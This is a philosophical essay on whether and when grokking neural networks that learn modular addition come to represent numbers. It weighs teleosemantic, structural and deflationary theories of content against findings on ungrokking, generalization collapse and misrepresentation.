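To account for ungrokking, the track-record version must specify whether content depends on a circuit's origin or its recent upkeep, a choice it could avoid while networks were only improving. Suppose that 3 + 6 is one of the removed problems and that the network now answers "6" to it. If content depends on origin, whatever remains of the circuit still has the function of adding, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, so the network could have a false state about a sum. If content depends on recent upkeep, the remains lose their content as training stops maintaining them, and the wrong answer is no longer about a sum. The track-record version can therefore treat ungrokking as a malfunction only by appealing to origin, while the whole-range version cannot treat it as a malfunction at all.

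The drawback is that the same wrong answer would be a mistake about numbers in one network but not in another. A network that had only ever memorized might also answer "6" to 3 + 6, but its state would not misrepresent a sum, because it never had a circuit for adding.

The two networks would probably also differ internally. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the whole table and continued training them on only 800 to 1,000 problems. Some still got about 70% of the removed problems right. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 problems to reach the same level. Apparently, a circuit can survive on a training set too small to produce one. A structural theorist can therefore explain part of the difference between the two networks by what is in them now, without also appealing to their histories.

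Accuracy on unseen problems can also collapse when the training set stays the same. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes an image-recognition network that grokked and then, after up to ten million steps without weight decay, fell back to about 50% accuracy on unseen images while its training accuracy remained perfect. In a similar experiment, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) found that the fall was less severe with weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a late collapse in a modular-addition network and interprets it as a kind of forgetting.

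In these cases a track-record theorist cannot say that training began to reward success on a smaller set of problems. A whole-range theorist would say that number content ends with the collapse. For an exploitation theorist, whether it ends depends on what happened to the circuit in the modular-addition network. If the network stopped relying on the circuit, number content faded as it does in ungrokking. But if the circuit stayed intact and something else outweighed it, the network's states could still be about numbers while its answers were wrong. Measuring restricted loss during the collapse would help distinguish these possibilities, since the loss would stay low only if the circuit could still answer the problems by itself.

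## Other readings of the change: understanding, subject matter, or no content at all

The dates for when number content begins or ends all depend on the assumption that grokking changes whether a network's states are about numbers. But perhaps the states were already about numbers at the end of memorization, and the network later came to understand numbers.

### Understanding the sums

Beckmann and Queloz hold that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as Claude's state for the Golden Gate Bridge connects its name with pictures of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. Principled understanding connects many facts through an underlying principle. People can know the facts without the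 principle, but those who grasp it can work out new cases without relying on remembered ones.

Their clearest example of principled understanding is Nanda and colleagues' network. They argue that its Fourier circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The circuit relies on facts of geometry, covers all the sums with one procedure, replaces a large store of separate answers and works outside the training set. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the circuit stops changing when training ends, so the network can't develop a new principle for a new kind of problem.

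A person can have beliefs about a sum without this kind of understanding. She might know that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 without realizing that the odd numbers from 1 upwards always add up to a square. If she then sees that each odd number of dots fits round two sides of the previous square to make the next one, she understands why the sums are squares, but her earlier beliefs were already about those sums. A track-record theorist can therefore accept everything Beckmann and Queloz say about the circuit and still date number content to about epoch 1,400.

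The comparison with her is imperfect because her new principle connects beliefs she already has and keeps. The Fourier circuit forms alongside the stored answers without taking them as inputs, and weight decay then removes the stored answers. The circuit does unify the facts in the training table, but it doesn't follow that the memorizing network ever represented those facts.

The three kinds of understanding also form a hierarchy, with concepts at the bottom. The memorizing network receives each number only as a single token, so it is hard to find a concept of a number in it. In a clock network after grokking, all 113 problems with the same sum lead to roughly the same point on each circle, much as many descriptions and pictures of the bridge lead to the same state. If principles require concepts, the network may acquire its first concept of a sum together with the principle. Understanding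 and number content would then begin together, and the success theorist would gain nothing by separating them.

The understanding reading also has to say when understanding begins, and so whether a mechanism counts before it determines any answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. When one Claude model adds 36 and 59, one mechanism puts the sum at roughly 92 while others work out its last digit. In other models, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic of an argument correctly but is outweighed by mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound. Similarly, while a grokking network is forming its circuit, stored material outweighs that circuit on unseen problems.

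### A change of subject

Another possibility is that the network's states have content throughout, but their subject matter changes. They might be about tokens, pairs or stored labels before grokking and about sums afterwards. Success theories could then be right about the early states and structural theories about the later ones.

False labels show how this would work. Suppose the training label for 5 + 4 was "6", and one group of neurons favours "6" while another favours "2", as in the networks that Doshi and colleagues analysed. The first group is wrong if both represent the sum, and the second is wrong if both represent the label. On the change-of-subject reading, the first correctly represents the label and the second correctly represents the sum, so they don't contradict each other even though they compete to determine the answer.

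A success theorist needs a reason to treat the two groups differently, since the training program marks every answer against the same file of labels. If a state represented the condition under which its answer passes, both groups would represent labels. On the standard teleosemantic rule, as Artiga states it in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, a state instead represents the condition that explains why the behaviour it led to succeeded in the past. The stored answer to 5 + 4 succeeded because that problem had that label. The circuit succeeded on most of its problems because their labels were sums, and it failed where they weren't. This rule gives the two groups different contents, but to apply it the theorist has to find out how each group produces its answers, which can't be learned from the training program's marks.

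Structural theorists would have to concede that the early states have content without exploiting a structural correspondence. Shea can accept this, since he thinks correlation alone can give a state content. A theorist who thinks all content requires structure would instead have to say that grokking gives the network its first subject matter rather than a new one.

Baker and colleagues suggest that different research projects may need different concepts of representation, which gives some independent support for using both theories. One researcher may want to know what information an embedding carries, and another how the embedding affects the answers. But the change-of-subject reading favors the structural theorists in the original disagreement, which was about number content. On this reading, number content begins with the circuit, as they claim, and the success theory applies only to content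 about labels.

### Content as an interpreter's gloss

Frances Egan would reject the search for a date altogether. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that any special relation makes a state a representation. She thinks vehicles are real but that people assign contents to them for particular purposes, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none.

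On Egan's account, a scientific theory of an ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps and structures it uses, and how its states vary with its surroundings. This is enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds and when it fails. Content belongs to an informal "gloss" that connects the theory with the ability people wanted to explain. In Egan's example, a theorist interested in a frog's place in its environment may describe the state that triggers its tongue as representing a fly, while one interested in how the frog's visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". On her view, no further fact makes one of these descriptions the right one.

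Numbers complicate this view. Egan distinguishes cognitive content, such as flies and edges, from mathematical content, the numbers that a mechanism's states stand for when we describe it as computing a function. In her earlier paper, the function is part of the theory and only cognitive content is a gloss. An adding network deals only with numbers, so its content would seem to belong to the theory. But in the later summary, Egan says mathematical content also has a pragmatic justification, because it describes a mechanism's causal organization compactly. She sees little point in asking whether the states really represent those numbers.

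The question then becomes when "it adds" is a useful description of a grokking network. It is a poor description at epoch 1,400, because the network gets almost every unseen problem wrong, and a very good one after grokking. In between, its usefulness depends on what we want to know. It still doesn't help us predict answers to unseen problems, but it does help explain why removing the key frequencies raises the loss on training problems. This view fits the gradual change that researchers measured, and it doesn't require anyone to find the moment when content appeared.

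Egan's critics doubt that she can keep even the mathematical function free of interpretation. Shagrir's example, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, is an electrical gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "or", but if low voltage means "true", it computes "and". Shagrir describes two ways of connecting the gate to sensors and a movable arm. In one set-up the "or" reading explains the arm's movements, and in the other the "and" reading does. He thinks that what the voltages represent in each set-up determines which function the gate computes, so content is part of the computation and not just a gloss on it.

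The same problem arises for a network that adds on a six-position clock, since renaming its tokens turns its sums into products on a seven-position clock. Both descriptions capture its causal organization equally well, so compactness doesn't favour either. Egan could reply that the choice matters only to someone explaining a particular device, but then the function is part of the gloss too, and the theory is left with only the pattern that addition and multiplication share.

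Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends realism by accepting Egan's standards. For content to belong to the theory, scientists must classify states partly by their content, in such a way that changing the content would change what the system does or how it does it, and something other than the researchers' convenience must determine the content. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition meets both conditions, because what the states represent depends on what the system itself can distinguish and decode.

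The adding network gives a mixed result on this test. If we rename every number t as 14t, each state except the one for 0 stands for a different number but no weight changes, so content about particular numbers fails the first condition. Content about the structure of addition meets it, because replacing the circuit with a list changes how the network works even if all the answers stay the same. Structural content also meets the second condition, because the network's own output weights respond to the waves at the key frequencies, regardless of what researchers find convenient. Egan's view seems right about which number a state stands for, and Heemskerk's seems right about the structure.

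Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, also accepts mathematical content but disagrees with Egan's view of cognitive content. His defence is about the relationship between a perceiver and her environment, so it doesn't apply to a network that perceives nothing. And Egan could still say that the structure Heemskerk's test picks out is just part of the mechanism. Calling it content is worthwhile only if that helps explain something.

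### Explaining the right answers

People often use content to explain success. In Artiga's example, John gets a beer because he correctly believes there is one in the fridge. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) doubts that success theories can make sense of such explanations. He argues, in a passage Artiga quotes, that a correspondence between a belief and the world can explain success only if the two are separate facts. Shea compares the problem to Molière's joke that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Cummins relies on the same point when he calls use theories vacuous.

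This is a serious problem for the whole-range version, which makes success on every problem a condition of content. The track-record version is less vulnerable. Artiga replies that teleosemantic content depends on past success, so it can help explain a present success that is not part of it. He compares such content with a biological adaptation, which may no longer be useful. Elephants' tusks, for example, are adaptations that now attract hunters. Godfrey-Smith himself had noted that these theories appeal to past success.

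Shea still finds such explanations thin, since they only add one more case to an earlier pattern. He therefore requires a state to carry information about what it represents, meaning that the represented condition is more probable given the state. Artiga answers that true and false states of the same type carry the same information, so that information can't explain why one succeeds and the other fails.

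Fisher's *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* reverses Godfrey-Smith's worry, arguing that content can explain success, but only if our theory of content links the two. One reason is that without such a link, it would be a coincidence that true representations tend to produce successful behaviour. Ready-made sine and cosine embeddings, for example, do not explain any right answers until the later weights can use them. Exploitation theorists can agree, because they also require a link with success, though theirs is between success and the structural match.

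The roughly 8,900 unseen problems provide a better comparison. The network goes from getting nearly all of them wrong before grokking to getting nearly all of them right afterward. Its record on the training problems is the same at both points, so that record can't explain the change.

A success theorist can do better by following Artiga's account of honeybees. Bees dance to signal the direction and distance of nectar, and a bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before. Natural selection favoured a mechanism that matches dances to places by a rule, rather than any particular dance, and the rule gives the new dance its content. Training may similarly have favoured a mechanism that matches pairs of tokens to answers by a rule, so the right answer to an unseen problem is a new product of a mechanism that worked before. This account does more than restate that the network succeeds.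 But an enormous number of rules fit the training answers, and we have to describe the circuit to explain why the network follows addition on unseen problems.

History may also not explain success at all. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* argues that the causal connections that some theories say give a representation its content are irrelevant to explaining practical success. The swamp network supports a similar conclusion about training history, since it gives the same right answers without having been trained. Training explains how an ordinary network got its weights, but not why those weights produce sums.

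Structural correspondence does help to explain this, because the circuit uses the same formula whether or not the problem was in the training set. The explanation also predicts which errors would follow if an experimenter disturbed the embedding for one number. On the 113-position clock, 225 problems contain a given number. The network should become prone to errors on those 225, whether or not it was trained on them, but not on the other 12,544. If the network instead stored its answers in a list, damage to one entry would affect only one problem.

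Egan could object that the weights already explain every answer. They explain why the network answers "2" to 1 + 1, but whether "2" is right also depends on the operation. If we checked the answers against subtraction instead, a network that adds perfectly would get only 113 of the 12,769 problems right, those in which the second number is 0. An explanation of the network's success therefore has to include how the circuit is related to addition. Egan can include that relation in her theory and refuse to call it content, but then she and the structural theorist agree about what explains the answers to unseen problems and disagree only about whether to call that relation "content".

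### Wrong answers on unseen problems

When the memorizing network answers "6" to 3 + 6, does it have a false belief about the sum, or no belief about it? A "belief" here is just a state whose content can be true or false.

The information in the network doesn't settle this. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing glasses that flip her view reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual system carries as much information as before, yet it seems to misrepresent where the object is. Similarly, the embeddings for 3 and 6 identify both numbers perfectly even when the network's answer is wrong.

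Beckmann and Queloz describe two views of what makes it possible to apply a concept incorrectly. On one view, it is enough that other people can assess the result. This view resembles the checker-only version and makes "6" a false belief about the sum. The problem, as before, is that even an untrained network would then have false beliefs about sums.

On the other view, a state can be wrong only if it has the function of representing something, and selection during training can provide such functions. Artiga holds that a honeybee's new dance can be false, as when there is no nectar at the place it indicates, because the rule behind earlier dances also applies to the new one. A grokked network with a damaged circuit could have a false belief about an unseen sum for the same reason. This reasoning is much harder to extend to the memorizing network, because no known rule connects its "6" for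 3 + 6 with its successes on other problems.

A track-record theorist can therefore say that the memorizing network has no belief about 3 + 6, but also says that it has a true belief about 5 + 4, which was in the training set. At this stage, the network could have true beliefs about sums but not false ones, even though the two answers may depend on many of the same weights. This is a serious drawback for a theory that has to allow for misrepresentation. The whole-range version avoids this asymmetry by denying the memorizing network any beliefs about sums, but it has trouble allowing for false beliefs at any stage.

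If the memorizing network's states are about stored labels, its answer "6" for 3 + 6 is about a label that the training file doesn't contain. The answer would be like a claim about the phone number of someone who has no phone. Philosophers disagree about whether such claims are false or neither true nor false, so "6" might or might not count as a false belief about the label. The experimenter's file of held-back labels does have an entry for 3 + 6, but training never used it.

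On Egan's view, whether the answer expresses a false belief depends on the gloss. Someone who describes the network as an adder will call "6" a mistake, someone who describes it as a list will say it has no entry for 3 + 6, and neither of them is missing a fact. A commenter on Egan's summary objected that theorists already interpret a system when they choose which of its abilities to explain, so they can't keep interpretation out of the theory. The objection has some force here, since grokking is defined as a rise in the share of right answers. Egan replied that a theory can explain something described in terms of content without using content in the explanation.

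Structural theorists who require exploitation will say that the memorizing network has no belief about 3 + 6. They then have to accept that tests of its accuracy don't measure how many true beliefs about sums it has. This seems a minor problem, because the network's wrong answers do not look like mistakes about numbers. In Swaroop's networks, the wrong answers may have come from reusing the answers to training problems.

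By contrast, the idealized circuit with its point for 5 turned by 20 degrees answers "4" to 5 + 5 because its state lands closer to the point for 4 than to the point for 3. It is natural to say that the network represents the sum as 4 and is wrong. But its structure alone doesn't make it wrong, since a state near the point for 4 would represent 4 perfectly well. It is an error only because the correct answer is 3. To account for false beliefs, structural theorists therefore need a task or target that the structure doesn't supply.

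On their theory, a network can have a true belief about a sum during circuit formation and still give the wrong answer. This happens if the circuit already represents sums but stored material outweighs it on an unseen problem. The network's answers then no longer show what it represents, so the theorist has to rely on measurements such as restricted loss.
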